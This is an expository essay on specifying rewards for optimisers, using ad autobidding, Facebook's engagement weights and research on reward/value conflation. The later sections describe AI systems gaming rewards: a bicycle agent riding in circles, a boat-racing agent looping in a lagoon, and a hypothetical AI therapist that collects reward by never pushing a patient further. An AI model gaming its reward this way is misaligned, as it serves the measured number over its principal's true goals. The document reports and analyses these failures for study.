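# Specifying Value for an Optimiser When the Desired Outcome Is Hard to Measure

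## The advertiser, the bidding system and the argument to be tested

An optimiser is a system that chooses actions to make a given number as large as possible. Companies use optimisers to rank videos, set prices and buy advertising. The *principal* is the person or organisation the optimiser acts for, and the *stated reward* is the number the principal gives it to maximise. The principal's *true priorities* are everything the principal cares about, weighted as the principal would weight them with full information. Value alignment is the problem of getting an optimiser to serve the true priorities when it maximises the stated reward.

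Economists have long studied a version of this as the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates authority to an agent whose actions may not reflect her interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats AI alignment as a problem of the same kind. A human agent, however, has interests of his own, like the estate agent who would rather have a quick sale than a good price. In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the artificial agent has no such interests and no connection to the principal's wishes beyond the objective it receives, so any conflict comes from what the objective leaves out. The paper's example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because the wish was an incomplete statement of what he wanted.

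Advertising is a convenient place to study the problem because advertisers literally enter the stated reward on a settings page. They used to set bids by hand, for instance one for each group of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes "autobidding", in which the advertiser supplies a high-level goal and a few constraints, and software turns them into a separate bid for every search. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* reports that more than 80% of the company's advertisers were using automated bidding by the spring of 2021 and that its software sets millions of bids a second, so nobody reviews them one at a time.

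### How the system makes one bid

Suppose someone searches Google for "invoicing software for small firms". Before the results appear, Google runs an auction for the ad positions on the page. An advertiser's bid is the most it will pay for a click, and it often pays less. Google lists six factors that decide which ads appear and in what order, including the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to. The bid is the part that the bidding system controls.

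To set a bid, the system starts from the signals available at that moment: the device, the city, the time of day, the browser, the exact words of the search, and whether this person has visited the advertiser's site before. It uses these to predict the chance that a click will lead to a *conversion*, a recorded customer action, such as a purchase, that the advertiser has asked the system to count. It also predicts the *conversion value*, the amount of money or points that the advertiser attaches to that conversion. Multiplying the chance by the value gives what a click is worth on average.

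The last ingredient is the target. An advertiser who chooses the strategy called Target ROAS (for "return on ad spend") states how much conversion value it wants for each dollar of advertising. In Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* the example is an online shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for every $1 it spends, a target of 500%. Call this ratio T, so that T is 5 for the shoe shop. A stylised formula for the bid is then:

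> bid per click = chance of conversion × expected value / T

"Expected value" here means the value a conversion is expected to have if one happens. If a click costs *b* and brings in *p* × *v* on average, its return is *p* × *v* / *b*. Setting this equal to T and solving for *b* gives the formula. If a conversion is worth $500 and the advertiser wants $2 back for each $1 spent (T = 2), a click from a searcher with a 2% chance of converting is worth $10, so the bid is $5. For a searcher with a 0.2% chance, the bid is 50 cents. If the advertiser raises T to 4, both bids halve, and it starts to lose auctions it used to win.

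Google's guide lists the inputs to a bid but not how they are combined, so the formula has to come from the research literature. *CIA* (2018), a paper on sponsored search in online shopping, gives a formula that is almost exactly the conversion rate times the item price, divided by the desired return. The paper reasons that a click usually costs no more than the bid, so an advertiser who bids this way should get at least the return it wanted.

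How good this bid is depends on the auction. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) considers an advertiser with a target cost per conversion and no budget limit, in a first-price auction, where the winner pays what it bid. Among rules that bid a constant multiple of target cost times predicted chance of conversion, the best multiple is 1. Any higher multiple pushes the average cost per conversion above the target, and any lower one misses conversions the advertiser could have afforded. (If every conversion has the same value *v*, a target return of T is equivalent to a target cost of *v*/T, and the two formulas agree.) In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the optimal bid that Aggarwal and colleagues derive is somewhat higher than the stylised one. Most clicks cost less than the bid, so the stylised bid would keep the average cost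 below the target, and the advertiser can use the difference to buy more expensive clicks.

Google's system tries to meet the target on average across all conversions, and it may lower bids when the recent return has fallen short, until the return recovers. The formula is therefore a simplification, but it correctly shows how bids change. They rise with the predicted chance of a conversion and the conversion value, and fall as the target rises. A budget can limit spending further, but nothing else the advertiser cares about enters the calculation.

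### Which actions steer the bids

Much therefore depends on what counts as a conversion. Google's *Conversion action* defines the term as a customer action "that you've defined as valuable to your business", which leaves the choice to the advertiser. Advertisers make this choice largely by setting actions as primary or secondary. Google's *About primary and secondary conversion actions* describes primary actions as the key actions that an advertiser selects for bidding and reporting. Secondary actions normally don't affect bids and appear only in a separate column of the reports, where the advertiser can monitor them.

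Google groups actions into "goals", such as purchases or lead forms. Google's *About conversion goals* says that an action normally steers a campaign's bids only if it is marked as primary and the campaign uses the goal that contains it. A primary lead form therefore has no effect on bids if no campaign uses its goal. But a secondary action also steers a campaign's bids if the advertiser puts it in a custom goal that the campaign uses.

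The advertiser also sets the weights. In one of the examples in Google's *Conversion values*, a business that values calls at $5 and sign-ups at $20 has thereby valued sign-ups four times as highly. The figures needn't be money that anyone receives. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding using value-based bidding for Search and Shopping*, they can be real economic values, such as revenue, or proxy values, such as a score for how promising a sales lead looks. (A *proxy* is any measure used in place of the thing that is really wanted.)

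The distinction between actions that steer bids and actions that are only reported has become a little less clear. Google notes that primary actions outside a campaign's chosen goals may still "enhance predictions". In 2026, Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* went further by introducing a trial feature, journey-aware bidding, which lets search campaigns with a target cost per conversion draw on records of goals they don't bid for. This changes the evidence available to the system but not the reward. If people who sign up for a newsletter often go on to buy, the sign-ups help to predict purchases, and the system bids more for similar people. Sign-ups that don't help to predict purchases add nothing to the bid, even if the advertiser values them.

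### A software firm

The advertiser in this example is an invented firm that sells software to small organisations and earns a $500 margin on each annual plan. It offers a free guide on its website, and 5% of the people who download it later buy a plan. The firm also gives charities a free edition of the software. The owners value this work, though it never earns them anything.

Neither the download nor the charity's use brings in revenue when it happens, but the firm wants them for different reasons. A download has *instrumental value*, meaning the firm wants it because it leads to something else the firm wants. If people who downloaded the guide stopped buying, the firm would have no reason to care how many downloads it got. The charity's use has *terminal value*, meaning the owners want it for its own sake. They never expected a charity to upgrade to a paid plan, so learning that none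 ever would wouldn't change their minds.

Advertising vocabulary tends to hide this. Google defines a micro-conversion as a completed activity, such as an email sign-up, which indicates that the user is moving towards a main conversion, typically a purchase. That fits the download. It doesn't fit the charity, which is moving towards nothing the firm can bill for. A broader sense of *micro-conversion*, any recorded action that brings no revenue itself, covers both, and it is closer to how the bidding system handles them: each is an event with a number attached. With all three actions set to steer bids, the firm's stated reward is

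> 500 × purchases + *d* × downloads + *c* × charity sign-ups

where the firm has to supply *d* and *c*. Leaving either action as secondary amounts to setting its number to zero. What *d* ought to be, given the 5% figure, is less obvious than it looks. And *c* has no sales figure behind it at all. Even a well-chosen *c* attaches to sign-ups, because the website can record those, while the owners care about charities actually using the software.

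Made-up numbers illustrate the effect of setting *c* to zero. Suppose a charity's treasurer searches for bookkeeping software. A click has a 0.1% chance of leading to a purchase and a 10% chance of leading to a sign-up for the free edition, and the owners would, if asked, value each such sign-up at $100. If T is 2 and *c* is zero, the system values the click at 50 cents and bids 25 cents. With T still at 2 and *c* at $100, it values the same click at $10.50 and bids $5.25, although the owners value the sign-up equally in both cases.

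### The argument

The worry about optimisers like this one can be put as an argument with five premises.

1. The optimiser pursues only what its stated reward counts.
2. Some things the principal values bring in no revenue, so someone has to set their weight.
3. Some effects of the optimiser's choices go unrecorded, or nobody can trace them back to those choices.
4. So the stated reward differs from the true priorities.
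5. The stronger the optimisation, the more this difference costs the principal.

**Conclusion:** a fixed reward limits how well anyone can align the optimiser with the principal's true priorities.

A change that Google made on 17 August 2026 illustrates the first premise in practice. It affects campaigns whose budget is too small to buy every conversion available at their target. Some of these campaigns had been beating their targets, so an advertiser with a target cost of $10 per conversion might be paying only $5. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* warned that such a campaign would move closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target, and that Google wouldn't lower it for them. If the campaign spends a fixed $100 a day, a full move to $10 would cut its daily conversions from twenty to ten. Google explained that the old behaviour was confusing and made results unpredictable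 when budgets changed, and its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* advises advertisers to enter an accurate target that reflects the goals of the business. The target is strictly a constraint that accompanies the reward, not part of the reward itself, but an advertiser who entered $10 and meant "at most $10, and less if possible" had not stated what they wanted, and until August this had made little difference to them.

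The second premise covers the software firm's *d* and *c*. The third covers effects with no recorded event to put a number on. For example, a reader might pass the guide to a colleague, who buys a plan months later from another computer, or an irritating ad might put someone off the firm for good. Google fills some of these gaps with "modelled conversions", estimates of conversions it can't observe directly. Even when a sale is recorded, some rule has to assign the credit for it to one ad or another (*attribution*), and the credit may go to an ad that made no difference.

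"Stronger optimisation", in the fifth premise, can be defined using the prediction model in Badanidiyuru's paper, which sorts people into clusters and predicts that everyone in a cluster will convert at the cluster's true average rate. A better model splits the clusters more finely. Suppose half the software firm's searchers are charities and half are businesses, and its system can't at first tell them apart. Businesses buy 1.9% of the time and charities 0.1%, so the system predicts 1% for everybody and, with T at 2 and only purchases counted, bids $2.50 on everybody. Many charities see the ad by accident. Then the model improves and separates the two groups, while the reward stays the same. The bid for a business rises to $4.75, the bid for a charity drops to 25 cents, and charities mostly stop hearing about the free edition. The firm sells more plans, and whether it is worse off overall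 depends on how much the owners care about the charities they no longer reach. The fifth premise claims that losses of this sort grow as optimisers improve.

There are stronger versions of the argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough leaves the principal worse off than at the start, with no bound on the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind tends to produce a catastrophe, while an agent acting at random is harmless because serious damage takes competence. The conclusion above is more modest, since it doesn't specify where the limit on alignment lies.

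The argument also applies only when the reward stays fixed and the optimiser works at full strength. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that a principal who keeps revising the objective can end up better off, and Marklund and colleagues find that a fixed objective yields valuable outcomes if the agent's capabilities are held to the right level. The argument therefore applies less fully to a firm that revisits its conversion values every quarter or caps the system's spending.

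## Putting a price on an action that brings no revenue

For many products, an advertiser who rewards only sales gives the bidding system too few examples to learn from, because sales are too rare or come too late. Google recommends that a campaign with a Target ROAS should have had at least 15 conversions in the last 30 days. If 5% of downloaders buy, the software firm needs 300 downloads to get 15 purchases.

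Google also recommends reporting a conversion less than seven days after the click. If an advertiser reports nothing in that first week, the system may take several months to get started. Google Ads doesn't record conversions that happen more than 90 days after the click, as the marketing analyst Ben Vigneron explains in Search Engine Land's *How to use proxy metrics to speed up optimization*. For products with longer purchase cycles, he looks for the event within those 90 days that best predicts a sale and uses that instead.

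Google advises advertisers to pick a single stage on the path from first enquiry to sale and bid for that. The final purchase may have the most accurate value, but if the wait for it is too long to manage, Google suggests considering an earlier stage, such as a qualified lead (a potential customer whom the business has checked and found promising). Google's *Your guide to value-based bidding* favours accuracy, telling advertisers to bid for the actions closest to the final sale and to use average values only when they can't report the value of each transaction. Where exact values are hard to determine, Google suggests proxy values that fit the business's priorities.

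In principle, the early stage is temporary. Sarah Stemen, who runs an advertising agency, writes in Search Engine Land's *Why too many micro-conversions hurt PPC performance* (PPC is pay-per-click advertising) that she would start phasing out micro-conversions at 30 real conversions a month and drop them from bidding at 60. But one practitioner she quotes warns that switching can mean "starting over to a large extent on system learning". Google's *Stay on Maximize conversions with a Target CPA and change conversion goal* says such moves may have hurt performance for a while in the past, and recommends recording the later action for two or three sales cycles before bidding on it. An advertiser may well therefore keep a proxy longer than necessary.

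### Which early actions predict a sale

Some early actions predict purchases much better than others. In 2012, when advertisers commonly judged display ads by clicks, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues tested whether clicks were a good measure. Their paper, *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, covered 58 campaigns for well-known brands, in industries from airlines to shoes. In about half of these campaigns, fewer than one ad in a million led to a purchase, so collecting even 100 purchases to train a model would have taken more than 100 million ads.

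For each campaign, Dalessandro and colleagues showed ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months. They recorded which browsers clicked, visited chosen pages on the brand's website, or made a purchase. For each campaign, they then trained separate models to predict clicks, site visits and purchases, and scored all three on how well they identified purchasers.

One score is the number of purchases among the fifth of browsers that a model ranks highest, divided by the number expected by chance. With the fullest data on each browser, models trained on site visits averaged 1.61, so they found buyers better than models trained on purchases, which averaged 1.21. Models trained on clicks averaged 0.91, slightly worse than chance. A second measure is the probability that a model ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer. The click models averaged 0.49 on this measure,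 and guessing would give 0.5.

A model trained on site visits as a proxy could beat one trained on purchases because visits are plentiful, and a model trained on a handful of purchases mostly learns noise. Visitors and buyers aren't quite the same people, which introduces some error, but less than the noise did. The advantage came mostly from campaigns with few purchases. In the few campaigns with many purchases, neither kind of model was clearly better.

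This is good evidence for using a proxy when purchases are scarce, but the ads in these experiments went to random people, so nobody was yet using site visits to decide who should see them. Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that clicks were a bad proxy partly because the industry had spent years optimising for them, which produced flashy ads designed to make anybody click. Site visits could also become a bad proxy if enough advertisers paid for them.

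A model can also rank people correctly without establishing whether a visit is worth 50 cents or $50. To turn the scores into true probabilities of purchase, the advertiser still needs some purchases to calibrate them against.

### A price that is right on average

The usual way to price a micro-conversion is to multiply the chance of a later sale by the margin on that sale. For the software firm's guide, this is 5% × $500 = $25. Google's calculator does the same for a longer path, using the conversion rate at each stage and the value of the final sale. Stemen starts from the same formula but takes off 25%, because she thinks a price that is too low only slows learning a little, while one that is too high sends the budget to the wrong people. Her discount would bring the guide down to $18.75.

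Suppose the firm enters $25 as the value of a download, counts only downloads, and asks the system for as much conversion value as $1,000 will buy. All its past downloads came from audience A, office managers looking for invoicing software. A download from A costs $20, and 5% of these downloaders buy, so each download is worth $25 and gains the firm $5. Audience B consists of students who want a free guide for their coursework. A download from B costs only $5, because few other advertisers bid for these students, and 0.5% of the downloaders buy. Each download is therefore worth $2.50 and loses the firm $2.50, but is counted in the reward as a $20 gain.

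| $1,000 spent on | Downloads | Plans sold, on average | Actual result | Result according to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 50 | 2.5 | $250 gain | $250 gain |
| Audience B | 200 | 1 | $500 loss | $4,000 gain |

The system moves the budget to B. The 5% was a correct average of the downloads the firm had bought so far, but the system is choosing which downloads to buy next. For that it needs the marginal value, which is the value of one more download from a particular source. The average and marginal values can differ widely. If the firm spends $1,000 on each audience, it gets 250 downloads and 3.5 sales in total, so the average download is worth $7, but one more download is still worth $25 from A and $2.50 from B.

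Updating the price isn't enough. Once all the downloads come from B, the measured rate is 0.5% and the price falls to $2.50. But B still supplies four times as many downloads per dollar, so it looks four times as good as A at *any* single price, including Stemen's discounted one. If the firm also requires the system to at least break even, the system can't buy downloads from either audience, because both cost more than $2.50 per download. The firm then stops losing money on students but also gives up its profit from office managers.

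A cruder system, unable to tell the two audiences apart, would have bought a mixture and done less damage.

Stemen describes the same pattern in real accounts: a campaign's cost per conversion might fall by 40% because the system has moved from purchases to pageviews. She thinks this can happen even when each action has a value, because the volume of cheap signals outweighs the values. She gives no data for this, and it doesn't follow from how value-based bidding works. A pageview worth five cents and priced at five cents does no harm, however many there are. More likely, the price was about right for the average pageview but much too high for the ones the system targeted.

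Stemen and Vigneron disagree about which steps to reward. Stemen accepts adding an item to the basket, since every online buyer has to do it, and rejects downloads of white papers. Vigneron considers newsletter sign-ups dependable and baskets notoriously unreliable, because so many shoppers abandon them. But abandonment does no harm if the price put on a basket allows for it and all shoppers abandon at the same rate. It becomes a problem when the shoppers who abandon most are also the cheapest to reach, and an advertiser can find that out only from its own sales records.

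### Paying twice for one sale

The firm's full reward counts purchases as well as downloads, so it also counts the same value twice. Someone who downloads the guide brings in $25 on average, through the 5% chance of a purchase. If the download itself also earns $25, the reward averages $50 per download, twice what a download is worth. In Stemen's example, a shopper views a product page, signs up for a newsletter and puts an item in the basket. The system records three conversions from one click and then overbids for similar people, even if this shopper never buys. Following Google's advice to choose a single stage avoids this double counting.

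So what should *d*, the value of a download, be? If the system records every purchase and predicts purchases well, the answer is zero, because the whole worth of the download arrives with the sale. If some sales come too late to be recorded, *d* should cover only those. Say that, of every five downloaders who buy, two do so after the 90 days have passed. Then *d* is 2% × $500 = $10. (Research on reinforcement learning has a theory, "reward shaping", of which bonuses for intermediate steps leave the best course of action unchanged.)

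Counting purchases does help with the two audiences. If the system records every sale, $1,000 spent on A earns a reward of $1,250 plus 50*d*, and the same amount spent on B, the students, earns $500 plus 200*d*. The system therefore favours A as long as *d* is below $5. The textbook price of $25 is five times that limit, and even $10 would send the money to the students.

Even with *d* at zero, downloads can still help the system to predict purchases, as in Google's trial of journey-aware bidding.

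### When no sale will ever come

This arithmetic doesn't work for the charities. A charity's sign-up has almost no chance of leading to a sale, so the formula sets its value, *c*, to zero. Stemen's rule that an action shouldn't steer bids if it has no realistic financial value would also exclude these sign-ups. The rule makes sense for how far someone scrolled down a page, which matters only as a sign of future revenue, but the owners want charities to sign up even if no revenue follows.

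The owners can estimate *c* by asking themselves what they would give up. If they would give up one $500 sale to have two more charities using the software, each charity's use is worth $250 to them. If 40% of the charities that sign up go on to use the software, a sign-up is worth $100.

The firm can correct the 40% estimate by checking who logs in, but no sales record could show that the $250 is wrong. The owners might also give a different figure if they were asked about a donation instead of a lost sale, or about the two-hundredth charity instead of the second. The system, however, will assign $100 to every sign-up it can get.

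The problem of the two audiences recurs here. Some charities will be cheap to sign up and unlikely ever to open the software. With the guide, missing sales eventually show up in the firm's accounts, so somebody is likely to notice. But the accounts look the same whether or not the charities use the software, so the firm finds out only if someone checks.

### Facebook's price list

Facebook faced a similar pricing problem in late 2017, and its solution became public when a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed thousands of internal documents. The company had decided to rank News Feed posts by the "meaningful social interactions" they were likely to produce. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) described these as posts that inspire back-and-forth discussion and that people want to share and react to. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and said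 he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

Facebook's staff had a little over a month to decide what a like or a comment should be worth. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes and others extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The experiments measure instrumental value, much like the software firm's 5%. The survey was the closest Facebook came to asking what an interaction is worth for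 its own sake.

In the resulting list, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Points for interactions between people who only belonged to the same group were multiplied by 0.5, and those between strangers by 0.3. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs how the ranking used these weights. For each user and post, a model predicted the probability of each kind of interaction. The formula multiplied each probability by its weight, added up the results and adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Before that adjustment, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment would get 0.1 points for the like and 0.3 for the comment.

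This reward works like the software firm's but scores different actions, and it has the same weakness. A written comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words, so a furious insult could easily qualify. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's research looked quite limited because the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Many users surveyed also cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words attached could earn 30 points.

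The change worked by Facebook's own measures. The decline in comments slowed, and more people used the site each day in most of the tests. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking.

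Peretti and the party both had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but the findings of Facebook's own researchers are harder to discount. A November 2018 memo on links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and sites reported that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the company's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Quarrels were Facebook's equivalent of audience B, because they produced many comments and the formula gave those comments the same weight as any others.

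The magazine Reason (2021) objected that this story leaves out the "love" reaction, which earned the same 5 points as "angry" and was used about 25 times as often (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). The objection fairly corrects the idea that Facebook singled out anger for a reward, but the totals show little about which posts gained from the extra points. A rare reaction can still do harm if it is concentrated on the worst posts, and the data scientists found that "angry" was. The 30 points for comments probably mattered more than either emoji.

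Facebook kept changing the point values. It cut all emoji reactions from 5 points to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In the autumn of 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. An internal document from that July shows that staff had been choosing between 0 and 0.5 for "angry" and had asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had counted as 15 likes.

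After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. One document says that users' level of activity didn't change, so at least by then, rewarding anger wasn't helping Facebook even with its commercial goal.

Some other repairs met more resistance. Part of the formula favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Facebook had reduced the effect of this part for civic and health information, and early tests found less false content. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. She reported afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI is the meaningful-interactions score, so Facebook was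 using the proxy to decide whether to correct it.

Correcting a weight can also create new problems. Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. The Knight First Amendment Institute thinks this may have helped posts designed to start arguments, though it has no later documents to check this against.

The same weights also had to work in every country. According to an internal note from 2019, when all reactions still had the same weight, people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. In India the new ranking reduced the number of people using the Android app each day, and by September 2018 Facebook was giving more weight to video in 11 countries.

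Facebook later moved from adjusting the weight of individual actions towards downranking whole subjects. In 2021 it began to put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined more than five million posts from 40 news organisations and found that the algorithm changes made news less visible. Such changes reduce the reward for quarrelling about politics, but also for good reporting.

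### Would finer values solve the problem?

An advertiser might reply that these problems arise only when prices are crude. Google says that a single static value for each action may not capture how much transactions vary, and it offers several alternatives. Google's *Impact of conversion value rules on Smart Bidding and performance* describes a business that values every lead at $5 but knows that leads from California are worth twice as much. The business can set a rule that doubles the value of those leads when the system bids. Rules can also depend on the device or the audience. An advertiser can also score each lead individually, or use a prediction of "lifetime value", the amount a customer will spend over the whole relationship.

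This is the right remedy for the two audiences. If the firm can tell office managers from students, and prices a manager's download at $25 and a student's at $2.50, then spending $1,000 earns a reward of $1,250 from A and $500 from B, so the system stays with A. Facebook made the same kind of improvement when it gave "angry" and "love" separate weights.

But the firm first needs to know about the difference and have enough sales to measure it. At a rate of 0.5%, ten sales from audience B take about 2,000 downloads, which cost $10,000. Ten sales would still be consistent with a true price anywhere from about $1.20 to $4.60. A firm that turned to micro-conversions because it had too few sales is short of the data it needs to set finer prices. Even after the firm prices A and B separately, the system will look for the cheapest downloads within A, where the price is again only an average.

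Lead scores and lifetime-value models go further, since they can give each person a separate number. But they are still predictions based on past customers, and an optimiser that seeks high scores will find the people whom the model overrates. Statisticians have tests for whether an early measure can safely stand in for a later outcome, but these tests also need data on the later outcome.

Google's guide to value-based bidding says that advertisers who switch from a target cost per conversion to a target return get 14% more conversion value on average, at a similar return. Because the advertisers supplied those values themselves, the increase shows that the system is better at pursuing them, but not that they are accurate. Google's report on the Mexican bank Citibanamex is more informative because it counts credit cards actually booked, which rose 27% while the cost per card fell 7%. However,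 Citibanamex is only one customer, and Google chose to feature it.

Finer values do not fix *c*. A lifetime-value model trained on revenue will correctly predict that a charity using the free edition will spend nothing, and a rule that doubles that value will still give zero. The firm could write a rule that adds $100 for charities, and the system would then bid for them, but the $100 would have to come from the owners.

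## When a step towards the goal is rewarded as if it were the goal

The $25 price on a download failed because it was an average, and some downloads were worth much less. A reward for an intermediate step can also fail when every instance is equally useful, if the optimiser can keep collecting the reward without finishing the task.

Researchers met this problem early in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game where players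 score by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the course.

In both cases the reward for intermediate steps was large and the failure was easy to see, but a much smaller reward can have the same effect.

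### The reward and the value of a state

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains such failures by distinguishing a state's reward from its value. A state is the situation the optimiser is in, such as the bicycle's position. Its *reward* is what the principal gains from the state itself. Its *value*, in this technical sense, also includes the rewards that follow if the optimiser acts as well as possible from then on. For a chess player who cares only about winning, capturing the opponent's queen brings no reward, but the resulting position has a high value.

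A stated reward *conflates* the two if it has the form

> stated reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. (The definition ignores changes of scale and constants added to every state, since neither affects which behaviour is best.) At β = 1, the optimiser is simply maximising value as if it were reward.

Marklund and colleagues constructed an example with three states in which rewarding an optimiser for being in promising situations leads it away from the path a person would take.

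The optimiser spends most of its time in a "common state", which earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the "instrumental goal", a milestone that costs 1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which earns a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. With ε at 0.01 and M at 200, the numbers are:

| State | True reward per step | Value, compared with the common state |
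|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal (milestone) | −1 | about 195 |
| Terminal goal | 200 | about 198 |

The milestone has almost as much value as the goal, because the goal is only one step away. The best policy is to keep moving. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 200 − 1 = 199. That is about 1.95 per step, or ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) in general. The worst policy is to reach the milestone and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

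Suppose the stated reward is correct except that it credits the milestone with *m* instead of −1. Staying at the milestone earns *m* per step, while going round earns (200 + *m*)/102. Staying is better once *m* exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is about 1.98, or 1% of the final reward. Above that value, the optimiser stays at the milestone forever, and the principal gets the worst possible result.

The goal gives a reward of 200, but the optimiser can be there for only one step in 102, so a steady reward of 2 per step is better. Under the definition, a degree of conflation of about 1.5% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that no fixed degree is small enough to be safe. Whatever the minimum β, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the same outcome.

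The trap also depends on how far ahead the optimiser plans. If *m* is 10, an optimiser that counts only the next ten steps gets 100 by staying and at least 210 by moving on, so it moves on, but one that plans indefinitely stays. The more capable optimiser therefore serves the principal worse, as in the same authors' paper on catastrophe. This supports the argument's fifth premise.

### Does ad bidding have this structure?

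Marklund and colleagues think an environment is sensitive to conflation when it has some high-reward states that the optimiser can't visit often, and some high-value states that it can visit often but that earn much less reward than average. Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients try to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. If the stated reward is given for short abstentions, the therapist can collect reward indefinitely by never asking for more than a minute, whereas a cured patient leaves and earns the therapist nothing further.

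Their theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect the problem to be broader but leave a general proof to future work. They also concede that real rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

The software firm's campaign has the first property, since someone who buys an annual plan won't need another for a year. It seems to have the second as well, because downloads are plentiful, cost money and bring in nothing by themselves. But the campaign differs in two important ways. The system can't keep a customer at the download stage, because the customer decides whether to buy. Its bids also depend on the conversions expected from a single click, so it is more like the optimiser that looks ten steps ahead than the one that plans for ever.

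The system comes closer to the trap when it has to choose between finding new downloaders and advertising again to people who already have the guide. Suppose a follow-up ad costs $10 and raises a downloader's chance of buying by four percentage points, so it is worth $20. The same $10 would buy half a download from an office manager, which is worth $12.50. But if the reward counts downloads at $25 as well as purchases at $500, that half-download earns $25 and the follow-up ad still earns $20. The system therefore keeps buying new downloads, even though the follow-up ad is worth more. If the reward counted only downloads, the follow-up ad would earn nothing.

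This example involves no difference between audiences, and the $25 is exactly what a download is worth. But the damage is much milder than in the three-state example, because some downloaders buy without further encouragement. The firm spends $10 and makes a profit of $2.50, when it could have made a profit of $10. Ad bidding therefore meets the two conditions only in part. It would meet them more fully if the system planned each customer's whole series of ads and could postpone the sale.

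### How learned rewards absorb value

Designers can make this mistake without choosing to reward a milestone. A common way to produce a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward that explains their choices. The usual method assumes people judge each clip by the total reward within it and ignore what would happen afterwards.

However, people do look ahead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it takes a single step into what looks like a dead end, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. The second clip is worse if we count only the steps taken so far, but most people would prefer it.

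Marklund and colleagues work out what the usual method learns from such choices. Suppose each pair of clips shows two moves from the same state. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips, so people choose according to the value of the states where the moves end. The method has no term for value, so it records it as reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

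In the three-state example, the learned rewards would be 0, 195 and 198. Staying at the milestone then earns 195 per step, and going round earns less than 4. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value is enough to cause the same problem.

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy fit two quantities, the reward within the clip and the value of the state where it ends. They prove that, if people choose in this way, the method recovers their goals even when they are wrong about how the environment works. A person who wrongly believes that a dead end leads to the treasure will give it a high value, but not a high reward. Marklund and colleagues caution that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and their example leaves little room for error.

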